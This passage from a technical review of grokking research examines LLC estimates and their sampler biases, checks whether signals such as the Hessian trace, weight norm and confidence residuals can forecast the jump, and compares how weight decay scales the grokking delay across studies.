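2. Take many small steps from there. Each step combines the gradient of the training loss, random noise and a restoring force that pulls the weights back towards the checkpoint.
3. Discard the first steps and average the training loss over the rest.
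4. Subtract the checkpoint's own loss, which leaves the average excess loss.
5. Multiply by nβ, a setting that fixes the strength of the loss gradient relative to the noise.
6. Repeat with different noise and average the results.

In the two-weight example, sampling around the minimum of x² + y² without a restoring force gives x² and y² an average of 1/(2nβ) each. The average excess loss is therefore 1/(nβ), and multiplying it by nβ gives the correct LLC of 1. When the loss is x² alone, changing y does not affect it, so the estimate is 1/2, which is also correct.

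Tracking the LLC through a whole run is expensive. Cullen and colleagues use three sampling chains of 700 steps each, so one estimate takes 2,100 steps. Estimates at all 1,000 checkpoints of a run would take 2.1 million steps, more than twice as many as the training itself. (The commutator defect, another loss-landscape signal, needs no such sampling.)

#### What the restoring force does to the estimate

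The restoring force keeps the sampler near the checkpoint, but it also biases the estimate. Suppose the loss in one direction is a·x². With the settings of Cullen and colleagues (nβ = 30 and a restoring force of strength 5), that direction contributes

30a / (60a + 5)

to the estimate instead of the correct 1/2. A steep direction with a = 1 contributes 0.46, which is close. A shallow one with a = 0.01 contributes only 0.05, and doubling its steepness nearly doubles its contribution. In shallow directions, the estimate is therefore roughly proportional to curvature, although the true LLC doesn't depend on steepness at all.

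This kind of bias can be large. When Cullen and colleagues re-estimated the LLC of one trained model with different restoring forces and step sizes, the results differed by orders of magnitude. They therefore compare only estimates made with the same sampler settings. That is sensible, but the curvature changes during training, so the same settings can be accurate at one checkpoint and badly biased at another.

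Other sampler settings can also make the estimate unreliable. If the steps are too small, the sampler hardly moves and the estimate is close to zero. If they are too large, the sampler becomes unstable. If nβ is too low, the sampler can move to a different basin, and the estimate no longer describes the checkpoint.

LLC estimates can be misleading even for simple models. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of degree up to 1,000 to 500 data points. A polynomial is a regular model, so its LLC should be about half its degree, but the estimates were lower. A likely reason is that the inputs were limited to a short interval where high powers are tiny (at x = 0.5, x²⁰ is about one millionth), so their coefficients hardly affect the loss and the sampler treats those directions as flat. Above degree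 499, the data also can't determine all the coefficients. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different coefficients can give the same function on a short interval, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval.

#### Checkpoints that are not at a minimum

The method assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum, which is often false during training. If the loss at the checkpoint is 0.5 and the sampler moves to points with an average loss of 0.3, the estimate with nβ = 30 is −6, and a negative LLC is meaningless. Training loss on the plateau is close to zero, so the problem should be smaller there than during memorisation. A rise in the estimate early in training may therefore only mean that the network is getting closer to a minimum.

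### The first measurements on modular addition

Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, first tested the method on networks that had finished training. They trained some networks on modular addition and others on a random table, which a network can only memorise. In the networks that learned addition, the estimated LLC grew in proportion to the modulus p. In the memorising networks, the estimate grew roughly with p², as the number of table entries does. Up to p = 25, this estimate almost exactly matched the number of memorised entries, apart from a constant offset.

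This is good evidence that the LLC can distinguish networks that learned a rule from networks of the same design that memorised a table. It also seems to be little affected by some irrelevant differences. At the largest prime tested, networks had learned between four and seven copies of the circle rule at different frequencies, but their LLC estimates were within about 10% of each other. However, the memorising networks were trained on a different task, so the experiment doesn't give the LLC of an addition network that has memorised its sums and not yet grokked.

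Panickssery and Vaintrob then estimated the LLC at checkpoints during training. To stop the sampler from drifting towards lower loss, they restricted it to moves at right angles to the loss gradient at the checkpoint. They found that the estimates closely followed the test loss and concluded that the LLC is sensitive to the change from memorisation to generalisation. They also warned that estimates away from a minimum have no exact theoretical meaning and depend heavily on the sampler's settings.

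A reader replied that the curve didn't show where generalisation began. The estimate did start to rise faster around then, but the falling training loss could explain that. The objection is reasonable, especially since these networks generalised early in training, when both losses were still changing. A network with a long plateau is a better test, because its training accuracy has stopped changing by the time it generalises.

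### One hundred seeds of a quadratic network

Cullen and colleagues ran such a test with 100 random seeds. Their two-layer networks had 1,024 hidden units with squared activations and learned addition modulo 53 from 40% of the addition table, with a weight decay of 0.00001. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while validation accuracy stayed low for a long time.

The average LLC rose to a peak before the networks generalised, then fell while validation accuracy climbed. It kept falling after training and validation accuracy had both levelled off, then plateaued. Since training accuracy hardly changed after the first few epochs, the end of memorisation can't easily explain the later fall.

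The LLC peaks before the jump in accuracy but finishes falling after it, much like the fall in embedding rank that Truong measured, so whether it is early or late depends on which part of the curve is timed. A detector can't recognise a peak until the curve has dropped by some margin, which would shorten the lead. Cullen and colleagues also found that the LLC curve closely resembled the validation loss. Validation loss often starts to improve long before accuracy does, so the LLC might have a long lead over accuracy but almost none over the loss.

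#### Comparison with the Hessian trace

Cullen and colleagues also tracked the Hessian trace in the same networks. They estimated it by multiplying the Hessian by 100 random vectors, which avoids computing the full matrix. Like the LLC, the trace peaked before the networks generalised and fell as they did. But after the accuracies levelled off, the trace began to rise while the LLC kept falling.

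They suggest that late training simplifies the network further but also steepens the loss in the directions that still matter. This is possible because steepening a valley raises the trace without raising the LLC. For example, if one direction steepens from a = 1 to a = 2 while ten shallow directions flatten from a = 0.02 to a = 0.01, the trace rises by 1.8 but the LLC estimate falls by about 0.4.

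The earlier agreement between the two curves is weaker evidence than it looks. If most directions are shallow, the restoring force makes the LLC estimate nearly proportional to the Hessian trace, so the estimate and the trace would rise and fall together regardless of the true LLC. Cullen and colleagues don't report the curvature of individual directions, so it is unclear how much this matters. Repeating the estimates with a much weaker restoring force would help settle it. Until then, the early peak supports a change in curvature at least as well as it supports a change in the LLC.

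#### What an average can hide

The curves are also averages over 100 seeds, and an average can show a lead that no single run has. Suppose that in every run the LLC rises steadily from zero until the moment of the jump, then drops straight back to zero. Suppose also that the jumps are spread evenly between epochs 20,000 and 40,000. At epoch t, measured in thousands, a fraction (40 − t)/20 of the runs has not yet jumped, so the average LLC is proportional to

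t · (40 − t) / 20

The average local learning coefficient (LLC) across runs is highest at epoch 20,000, when the first run jumps. If accuracy goes from 0% to 100% at each jump, average accuracy reaches 50% at epoch 30,000 and 95% at epoch 39,000. The average LLC therefore peaks 19,000 epochs before average accuracy reaches 95%, even though the LLC in each run peaks at the same time as the accuracy jump.

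Cullen and colleagues shade one standard deviation around each curve. This shows how much the runs differ at a given epoch, but not whether the runs whose LLC peaked late also generalised late. To establish the order, one would have to compare the timing of the LLC peak and the grokking step within each run.

Their appendix plots the LLC for other moduli, widths, learning rates and weight decays, and they report the same relationship in all of them, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to one setting. But they give no lead times, so we can't tell from the plots whether the lead fraction depends on weight decay. Their files contain the accuracies and LLC values for each run, which may be enough to find out.

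Cullen and colleagues measure the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and validation accuracy over the whole run. Higher learning rates gave less severe grokking and a lower LLC peak. They suggest that large steps keep the optimiser out of complex memorising solutions, so it spends less time on the plateau. This is hard to separate from the simpler explanation that larger steps cover the same distance in fewer epochs. Their severity score is also zero for any run that ends below 95% validation accuracy, so a complete failure gets the same score as a run with no delay.

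The final LLC also depends on network size. Cullen and colleagues found that it grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width generalised. Panickssery and Vaintrob had found a much weaker dependence on size. In either case, a detector with a fixed LLC threshold would trigger at different stages in different networks, so the threshold should be set relative to each run's peak.

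### Comparing the LLC with other measures

A single run can at least avoid the problem with averages. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained one network on addition modulo 53 and compared its LLC with the number of features in its activations. To count the features, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large list. They then calculated each feature's share of the total activity and took the exponential of the entropy of those shares, which counts features much as effective rank counts directions.

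In this run, the LLC rose at first and then declined smoothly, while the feature count dropped sharply as features consolidated when the network generalised, around epoch 60. The LLC was already falling before the jump, but this is weak evidence that its decline predicts the jump, because a measure that declines smoothly through most of training will be falling before almost any later event.

The two measures had a correlation of 0.908 over the run despite their different timing. Bereska and colleagues take this as a sign that the feature count measures the model's complexity. They may be right, but as with singular-value entropy and Fourier alignment, a shared trend over training can produce such a correlation on its own.

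Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found a much weaker correlation with how much attention entropy varies between heads. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that set how much each position in the input draws on the others. A head's entropy is low if it concentrates on one position and high if it spreads its attention evenly. Measuring this variation takes much less computation than estimating the LLC, because the network already produces the attention weights.

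Verma compared the two measures at 11 checkpoints of one transformer trained on addition modulo 97 with a weight decay of 1. The correlation was 0.46, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.82, so the measures could be unrelated or strongly related. The uncertainty is probably larger than this interval suggests, because all 11 readings come from one run.

These checkpoints provide little evidence about grokking in any case, because at most one is from before the jump in test accuracy. Transformers with these settings typically grokked between epochs 100 and 200, and the checkpoints are at epochs 100, 500 and 1,000, then every 2,500 epochs from 2,500 to 20,000. The correlation therefore mostly reflects what happened after grokking, including the collapse of this network's test accuracy to 46% by the last checkpoint. A useful comparison would need several seeds and many checkpoints on the plateau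 before the jump.

### Does the change in free energy predict the wait?

Lakkapragada tested whether the free energy is related to timing after all. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to the energy barrier the molecules must cross. In Lakkapragada's version, the time from memorisation to generalisation depends exponentially on the difference in free energy between the two solutions.

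The main test used 500 small networks trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 53. Only 168 grokked. For these, Lakkapragada estimated the LLC before and after the jump, calculated the change in free energy, and plotted it against the logarithm of the waiting time. The fitted line had a negative slope, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in waiting times.

Lakkapragada considers the slope consistent with the hypothesis, but its direction is ambiguous. The paper defines the change as the free energy before grokking minus the free energy after, which is positive if the free energy falls, yet it also describes this change as negative. The proposed formula predicts that larger falls go with longer waits. The plot shows this only if it reverses the sign in the definition; if it follows the definition, larger falls went with shorter waits.

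The plot also leaves out the 332 networks that didn't grok, and losing the longest waits can change the slope of the line.

A second test used 60 tiny networks that go through several abrupt changes during training. The slope was positive with one method of detecting those changes and negative with another, and Lakkapragada judged the test inconclusive.

Even a clear result would be hard to interpret, because the rate in the Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier, not on the difference in free energy between the start and end states. Diamond has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature and pressure, but the barrier between them is so high that diamonds don't visibly turn into graphite. Similarly, a network could have a much better solution available and still take a long time to reach it. Lakkapragada did not measure the barrier between the memorising and generalising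 solutions, and lists how to estimate it as an open problem.

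## Tests of whether a signal can forecast the jump

Researchers found most of the leads described so far by looking back for an earlier change once they knew when a network had grokked. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports some of the longest. It tracks the commutator defect, which measures how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order. In one run on translating commands into actions, the defect passed ten times its baseline at step 3,000 and the network grokked at step 115,000, so the lead was 97% of the steps before grokking.

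Forecasting grokking from that run at step 3,000 would require knowing how often the defect rises tenfold in networks that never grok. The same paper mentions earlier arithmetic experiments in which curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not grok, so a tenfold rule might well have produced false alarms there.

Forecasting the jump is harder than finding afterwards that a signal changed before it, because the detector must also not trigger in runs that never grok. The experimenter must also fix the detector's threshold before seeing the test runs. Otherwise, they could pick the threshold that gives the best leads on those runs.

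### An alarm based on confidence in the right answers

Wang and colleagues tested a detector under these conditions. They trained two-layer transformers on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, for at most 6,000 steps. The detector works like this:

1. Every two steps, record the log-probability that the network gives to the right answer on each of 100 fixed training sums.
2. Summarise the 100 values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. These keep the shape of the distribution, which an average loss would hide.
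3. Divide training into windows of 500 steps, and in each window fit a linear rule that predicts the next quantiles from recent ones.
4. Start the rule from the beginning of the window, let it run to the end, and divide the size of its errors by the size of the actual readings. The result is called the residual.
5. Raise an alarm if the residual stays above ten times the run's own baseline for two windows in a row.

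A simple linear rule can track the distribution's steady drift but should fail when the network's answers start to reorganise. Unlike Golwala's class-distance ratio, the detector needs no held-out examples.

Wang and colleagues chose the tenfold threshold as a rule of thumb and then tested it on 17 runs with fresh seeds, 5 of which grokked. The alarm came before the jump in 4 of those 5 runs (80%), but it also went off in 6 of the 12 runs that did not grok (50%). The four true alarms came a median of 1,068 steps before the jump, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426.

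The median lead of 1,068 steps leaves out the fifth grokking run, where the alarm came after the jump. Including it reduces the median to 574 steps, with an interval from −226 to 2,426. With so few runs, the ends of these intervals are probably the shortest and longest leads. If so, the five leads were −226, 142, 574, 1,562 and 2,426 steps, and no run had a lead close to 1,068.

Observing two full windows also takes 1,000 steps. The paper doesn't specify whether the alarm is dated to the start or the end of that period. If it is the start, someone monitoring the runs live would have been warned in only two of them.

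### What an alarm is worth

Four of the ten early alarms (40%) were correct, which is only slightly better than the 29% of all runs that grokked. A detector that fired on ten runs picked at random would flag at least four of the five grokking runs 28% of the time.

Changing the threshold doesn't help much:

| Rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Alarms that were right | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
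| 5 times baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% | not given |

The strictest rule halves the number of false alarms compared with the middle one, but it also halves the number of true ones.

The value of an alarm also depends on how common grokking is. If a share b of all runs grok, the share of alarms that are right is

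0.8b / (0.8b + 0.5(1 − b))

With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 94% of alarms would be correct if 90% of runs grokked, but only 8% would be correct if 5% of runs did.

Wang and colleagues also report an AUROC of about 0.93. This is the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Here, 56 of the 60 possible pairs were in the right order. But the strictest rule missed three grokking runs and fired on three non-grokking runs, which would put at least nine pairs in the wrong order and limit the AUROC to 0.85. The AUROC probably uses scores from the whole run, including after the jump, whereas the table counts only alarms before it. If so, the AUROC overstates how well the residual forecasts grokking.

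The result also failed to hold on a second set of 16 runs, which reused seeds from earlier experiments. The main rule raised no alarms, so it missed all five grokking runs. Across both sets, it detected 4 of 10 grokking runs and gave false alarms in 6 of 23 others. Wang and colleagues say this second set does not validate their threshold. They also found that the rule failed at some other training-set sizes and gave shorter lead times on multiplication.

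Some of the false alarms may have been correct but very early. Here "non-grokking" means that a network had not grokked by step 6,000, but without weight decay, some of these transformers generalised only after more than 500,000 steps. An alarm that early is still of little use for timing the jump.

### Predicting whether a run will grok

A signal can predict whether a network will grok without showing when. Wang and colleagues compared 22 runs, scoring each by the highest value a measure reached during training. The AUROC was 0.98 for the weight norm, 0.99 for the size of its changes, and 0.41 for the residual. The residual did better on timed alarms. They set each measure's threshold to allow false alarms in half of the non-grokking runs with reused seeds, then tested it on runs with new seeds. The residual detected three of four grokking runs, with a median lead of 274 steps, while the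 norm raised no alarms.

The norm's success may mostly reflect the weight-decay setting. The default transformers averaged more than 99% test accuracy with a weight decay of 1, but only 33% without weight decay. Weight decay also directly affects the norm, so the norm could separate the two groups by reflecting a setting that the experimenters knew before training. A better test would use runs with the same settings but different outcomes.

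In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to predict grokking from the first 400 training steps. They removed the slow trend from the training loss and measured the strength of the remaining oscillations for transformers trained with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. A heat map of oscillation strength across these combinations looked similar to one of validation accuracy at step 10,000.

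The visual similarity between the maps is weak evidence for a reliable forecast at step 400, which would save a lot of computation. Notsawo and colleagues give no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate, and they count every network that generalises as grokking, even if there was no delay. Each point on the maps has different settings, which affect both the oscillations and generalisation, so the maps could look alike even if the oscillations contained no information beyond the settings.

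Deciding which runs had failed was also difficult. Notsawo and colleagues fitted a curve to predict how long generalisation takes for a given amount of training data, and counted a run as failed if it had not generalised within 1,000 steps after the predicted time. For half of the addition table, the curve predicts about 1,500 steps, so the cutoff would be about step 2,500. But the network they use to illustrate grokking, also trained on half the table, took about 7,000 steps to generalise.

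Later work has not settled how well the oscillations predict grokking. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, uses them as a baseline for other forecasters but gives no separate score for the oscillations. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* notes that they do not predict how long grokking will be delayed.

Several newer signals separate grokking from non-grokking runs almost perfectly, but often against controls that are easy to tell apart. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) tracks how far recent weight updates concentrate in a few directions. This signal appeared in all 12 grokking runs and only 1 of 24 controls, but 18 of the controls had no weight decay. The other six had the same weight decay as the grokking runs but learned different operations. One of these six showed the signal, so the more relevant false-alarm rate is 1 in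 6, with large uncertainty. The paper also measures the size of the change using values from after grokking, which a forecaster would not have.

*Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026) uses a similar signal with a fixed threshold. The signal fired in all 15 grokking runs and none of the 15 controls, but the controls had no regularisation. It also fired around epoch 174 in most seeds, so it gave little indication of which runs would grok sooner. In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), grokking and non-grokking runs diverged 100 to 200 epochs before the jump. That comparison includes no rule for when to raise an alarm, and some of the non-grokking runs use networks of other widths.

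### Predicting when it will happen

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* gives a formula that predicts the length of the plateau from the learning rate, the weight decay and the weight norm at memorisation, all of which are known when the plateau begins. The researchers fitted the formula's two constants on one setting and tested it on 26 runs with other learning rates and weight decays. The average error was 17.7%, although the longest plateau was 41 times as long as the shortest. This is about as accurate as one could expect, because plateau lengths varied by about 20% between runs with identical settings.

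But the formula predicts the typical delay for a setting better than it predicts which seeds will be fast or slow. The average error rose to 23% in a wider set of 46 runs, and was 67% for the smallest modulus (53). The test included only networks that grokked, so it doesn't show whether the formula can identify those that won't.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* tries to forecast when individual runs will grok, using runs that differ only in their random seed. It fits a curve to nine seeds that gives the time remaining as a function of the entropy of the network's activations, then applies the curve to the tenth. One step before the jump, the average error is 3.2%, or about 460 steps, since the networks grokked at step 14,360 on average. Predicting at that point that the jump would come on the next step would have been far more accurate.

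Over the whole plateau, the entropy-based forecast had a typical error of about 3,000 steps. Judging by the spread between seeds, always guessing the average grokking step would be off by about 4,000 steps, so entropy adds only a little information. The paper also reports an average advance warning of about 12,000 steps, counted from when the forecast first came within 20% of the true value, but that moment can be identified only once the true grokking step is known. Entropy also fell in simpler networks that never grokked, so a low value alone would give false alarms.

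Howe tested forecasters on 466 runs of arithmetic transformers and networks that classify handwritten digits, with thresholds chosen so that no more than 5% of the non-grokking training runs raised an alarm. On digits, a combination of several measures gave a median lead of 10,400 steps on held-out seeds, or 60% of the delay. On arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% limit. Some of the non-grokking arithmetic networks had formed the relevant structure but still could not generalise, and they showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jumps. Any detector that treats the appearance of structure as a sign that grokking is coming can therefore raise false alarms.

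Thresholds fitted on digits also failed on arithmetic, and vice versa. When Howe applied forecasters trained on ordinary digit runs to runs with altered training, the weight norm's median lead fell to zero, and the combined forecaster failed too.

A signal can also correlate strongly with the timing of the jump but come too late to be a useful forecast. Howe also trained 30 small language models that differed only in their seed, and forecast when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. An attention pattern needed for this ability formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, and the two times had a rank correlation of 0.977. A threshold on the training loss had the same correlation but was crossed only 50 steps before the ability appeared, when the change was already under way. Golwala's class-distance flag has a similar weakness on multiplication. Sivasankar's Fourier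 synchronisation often comes earlier but correlates only weakly with the grokking step.

### Controls for a timing claim

These tests suggest four requirements for any claim that a signal forecasts grokking:

- The test should include many non-grokking runs with the same settings as the grokking ones. Even with no false alarms in 15 runs, the true rate could be as high as 18%. It takes 59 runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. Howe also recommends including networks that cannot learn the ability by design, because a run that merely reached its step limit might have succeeded later.
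- The seeds should be fresh, and there should be enough of them to show whether the result holds from one batch to the next.
- The experimenter should fix the threshold, the baseline and the definition of grokking before the test. Wang and colleagues fixed their alarm threshold in advance, but chose the cut-off between grokking and early generalisation after seeing the data.
- For a forecast of when, the experimenter should report the error on held-out runs at a stated time before the jump, and compare it with simply guessing the average grokking step of other runs with the same settings. Reported leads should come with the number of missed and late alarms.

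## How weight decay changes the delay and the lead

To use the lead fraction as a test of whether grokking is one transition, researchers need to measure both the delay and the lead at several strengths of weight decay. Many sweeps measure the delay, which should grow as 1/λ according to the simplest theories, but very few measure the lead.

### How fast the delay grows

Verma trained 210 small transformers on addition modulo 97, at 13 strengths of weight decay. The time to grok, T_grok, fell from 1,090 epochs at λ = 0.1 to 83 epochs at λ = 2, with about ten steps per epoch. Grokking thus became 13 times faster when weight decay increased 20 times, whereas under a 1/λ law it would have become 20 times faster. Fitting a power law, T_grok ∝ λ^(−ν), to the two end points gives ν ≈ 0.86.

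Verma's own exponent, 0.757, is for a different formula, T_grok ∝ (λ − λ_c)^(−ν), where λ_c = 0.0158 is the fitted weight decay that separates networks that mostly memorise from those that mostly grok. Subtracting λ_c makes the predicted delay infinite at λ = λ_c, which lowers the exponent needed to fit the rest of the data.

The boundary may only reflect when training stopped. In a second set of runs, which covered four arithmetic operations and lasted 10,000 epochs, the boundary for the same small transformer was 0.0077. Extending the line through Verma's two end points to that value gives a delay of about 9,900 epochs, almost the full length of the runs, so networks with weaker weight decay might have grokked if training had continued. In a related calculation, Verma uses the speed at which the weights relax to get a boundary of 0.0124 for the main set. The boundary also varied between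 architectures, from 0.014 for a Mamba network to 0.051 for a plain feedforward network. Stronger weight decay helps only up to a point, since all the attention heads collapsed onto the same pattern at λ = 10.

Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time, with shared layers and a separate readout for each task. With three seeds at each setting, the average grokking step rose from 13,133 at λ = 1 to 97,933 at λ = 0.1. These two averages give an exponent of 0.87, close to the one calculated from Verma's end points, but the exponent was 1.12 between λ = 0.1 and 0.5 and 0.30 between 0.5 and 1. Without weight decay, no network grokked within the training budget.

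Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, varied several settings at once. The sweep covered 384 combinations of task, network width, amount of data, learning rate and weight decay, using feedforward networks and up to 150,000 steps. For the 297 runs that grokked, the best fit was

T_grok ∝ width^(−0.27) · data^(−2.04) · (learning rate)^(−0.50) · λ^(−0.64)

Each combination had only one seed, so Kataria reran ten of them with five seeds each. The grokking step typically varied by 8% between seeds. The text gives 18% as the largest variation, but a table lists one setting at 68%, and one of that setting's five seeds failed to grok. Variation of 8% is far too small to turn an exponent of 1 into 0.64.

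Kataria also left out each weight decay strength in turn and predicted the grokking steps at that strength from the others. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.51, and one in ten was off by a factor of more than 3.36. Over the sweep's thirtyfold range of λ, the changes in grokking steps predicted by exponents of 0.64 and 1 differ by a factor of 3.4. The fit therefore describes the average effect of weight decay much better than it predicts the grokking steps at any single strength.

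Kataria also proposes that generalisation is suppressed below λ ≈ 1, however long training lasts, but the sweep contradicts this. One setting with λ = 0.1 grokked in all five seeds, after 13,120 steps on average. As with Verma's boundary, the simpler reading is that many runs with weak weight decay were stopped too early to grok.

The exponents below for Xu and for *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* come from the average or median times at the ends of each range.

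| Study | Range of λ | Exponent ν |
|---|---|---|
| Verma, from the end points | 0.1 to 2 | 0.86 |
| Verma, fitted to λ − 0.0158 | above 0.0158 | 0.76 |
| Kataria | 0.1 to 3 | 0.64 |
| Xu, two tasks | 0.1 to 0.5 | 1.12 |
| Xu, two tasks | 0.5 to 1 | 0.30 |
| Xu, three tasks | 0.1 to 1 | 1.10 |
| *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* | 0.00001 to 0.0002 | 0.80 |

In the talk *Same features, different encodings*, Manning-Coe (2025) describes a power law over more than four orders of magnitude of weight decay, but the abstract doesn't give the exponent.

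### Why the exponents differ from 1

The grokking step includes the time a network takes to memorise, which hardly depends on λ. In the earlier example of a network that memorises at step 500 and groks 1,000/λ steps later, the exponent for the grokking step between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 is 0.85, even though the plateau's length is exactly proportional to 1/λ. This probably affects Kataria's exponent, because a quarter of the settings use 97% of the table for training and can have only a short plateau. Kataria did find that weight decay had a weaker effect with more data.

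Excluding networks that did not grok also lowers the exponent. At λ = 0.1, where the delays are longest, fewer than 60% of Kataria's networks grokked, and the fit leaves out the rest, which are the slowest runs.

When weight decay is strong, something else seems to limit how soon some networks grok. Xu's two-task networks grokked only slightly sooner at λ = 1 than at 0.5, although the same doubling of λ roughly halved the grokking step on three tasks. In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, test accuracy reached 50% at epoch 101 with λ = 0.0002 and at epoch 102 with λ = 0.0005. This would happen if features needed a minimum time to form, because shrinking the weights faster could not bring the jump forward any further. But strong weight decay might also slow the growth of the features, so these results alone do not establish a second process.

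The exponent can also exceed 1. In the norm-separation law, the logarithm of the norm ratio grew slightly as λ fell from 1 to 0.1. This growth alone would raise the exponent to 1.07, close to Xu's 1.10 and 1.12.

### Is the plateau mostly decay?

The 1/λ prediction makes the most sense if the network's weights mostly just shrink during the plateau. Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Grokking vs. Learning* by comparing the direction of the weight updates with the direction that leads straight to zero weights.

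On one task, the network classified 16 × 16 grids of up and down spins from a model of a magnet as belonging to the ordered or disordered phase. Before the jump, the updates moved the weights almost straight towards zero, and the features did not change. The finished network relied on the energy of the grid, which depends on how many neighbouring spins differ, but its hidden units did not track the energy any better until the jump.

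On addition modulo 113, the updates pointed much less directly towards zero than on the magnet task, and the hidden units kept concentrating on single frequencies throughout the plateau. A measure of the features would therefore change before the test-accuracy jump on addition but not on the magnet task, where the weight norm should fall early.

The difference may come partly from the set-up. Manning-Coe and colleagues made the magnet network grok by multiplying its initial weights by about three or more, which left large weights to decay. In a talk, Manning-Coe described exponential decay of the weights as typical of the plateau, but the addition result shows that other changes can happen at the same time.

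### The norm at which networks grok

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) recorded the weight norm at grokking, defined as 90% test accuracy. They trained feedforward networks without layer normalisation on modular addition, with 12 to 16 seeds per setting. At p = 59 and λ = 1, the norm at grokking was between 54.8 and 56.4, whether the training set held 30% or 65% of the table. At λ = 3, varying the learning rate tenfold changed the grokking step sevenfold, but the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1.

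The norm fell as weight decay increased, from about 63 at λ = 0.3 to 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3. It rose with the size of the task, from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97.

Because the norm at which the networks grok depends on weight decay, changing λ can change whether the norm crosses a fixed threshold before or after the jump. With a threshold of 60, the norm would cross before the jump at λ = 1, where the networks grok at a norm of 55. At λ = 0.3, they grok at a norm of 63, so the norm would cross the threshold after the jump or not at all.

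A nearly constant norm at grokking is also weaker evidence for a critical value than it looks. At λ = 1, weight decay alone would halve the norm in about 700 steps, but these networks took around 4,000 steps to grok. The gradient must therefore have been counteracting the decay for much of the plateau, as in Golwala's division run. Once the two nearly balance, the norm will be almost the same whenever the jump comes.

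Kataria found a much larger fall in the norm. In all 14 tracked runs with a clear plateau, the norm was lower at grokking than at memorisation, with a median of 0.42 times its value at memorisation. If the fall was roughly exponential, the norm fell to 75% of that value about a third of the way through the delay. Golwala could have missed a fall like this because the baseline was taken late.

### Holding the norm fixed

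Truong and colleagues then changed the norm directly. Once a network had memorised its training sums, they rescaled all its weights after every step to keep the total norm at a chosen value. Runs with different target norms had the same starting weights, training data and early training.

Every network that grokked did so at the norm at which Truong and colleagues held it, so grokking required no particular value. But the held norm had a large effect on the delay:

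| Held norm | Relative to the usual norm at grokking | Median grokking step |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

In a finer sweep of ten norms, the grokking step T_grok was proportional to e^(7.64ρ), where ρ is the held norm divided by its usual value at grokking. Raising the norm by 10% therefore roughly doubles T_grok. The formula holds up to ρ = 1.25, above which the delay grows more slowly. At ρ = 1.30, no network grokked before step 20,000, so a shorter experiment would have made a high norm appear to prevent grokking.

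The rescaling itself does not seem to cause the delay, because networks held at their usual norm grokked about as fast as unconstrained ones. When Truong and colleagues changed the norm only once and then let training continue normally, the grokking step stayed within about 15% of its usual value because the norm drifted back.

The paper argues that weight decay can't reproduce the delays seen at high norms because it can only lower the norm. But it compares networks held at a fixed norm with free ones only at λ = 1 to 8, and its free networks at λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of 63. If the grokking step grows as 1/λ, a free network at λ = 0.3 would grok at about step 13,600, almost the same as the 13,426 steps for a network held at a norm of 62.8. Over this range, holding the norm high may have much the same effect on the delay as weakening the weight decay.

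The norm matters less in networks with layer normalisation, which makes much of the network insensitive to the overall size of its weights. In a one-layer attention model with layer normalisation, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% as the amount of data changed, but the norm of the readout varied by only 3–5%. Holding the norm of any one group of weights high delayed grokking by at most about a factor of two. Without layer normalisation, the norm affected the delay even more than in the feedforward networks. Raising the held norm from 85% to 115% of its usual value increased the median grokking step from 718 to 73,966.

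This limits how far the result applies to the sweeps above, because Verma's and Xu's transformers use layer normalisation. Weight decay clearly changes the delay in these models, but the total weight norm may be a poor measure of what weight decay does.

On a parity task, the norm at grokking still depended on weight decay and hardly on the learning rate, but it also changed with the amount of data. Truong and colleagues found that holding the norm high on this task had the same effect as weaker weight decay.

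### Grokking while the norm grows

Some networks grok while their norm rises. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network without weight decay on a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits. Test accuracy began to rise quickly after about 100,000 steps and peaked near one million, while the norm increased. By ten million steps, accuracy had fallen to about 50%.

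Prakash and Martin measured the shape of the weights by fitting a power law to the largest eigenvalues of each layer's correlation matrix. A smaller exponent means that a few directions are much stronger than the rest. As the network generalised, the average exponent fell from 4.0 at the end of the plateau to 2.9 at peak accuracy. The weights can therefore become more structured while their total size grows.

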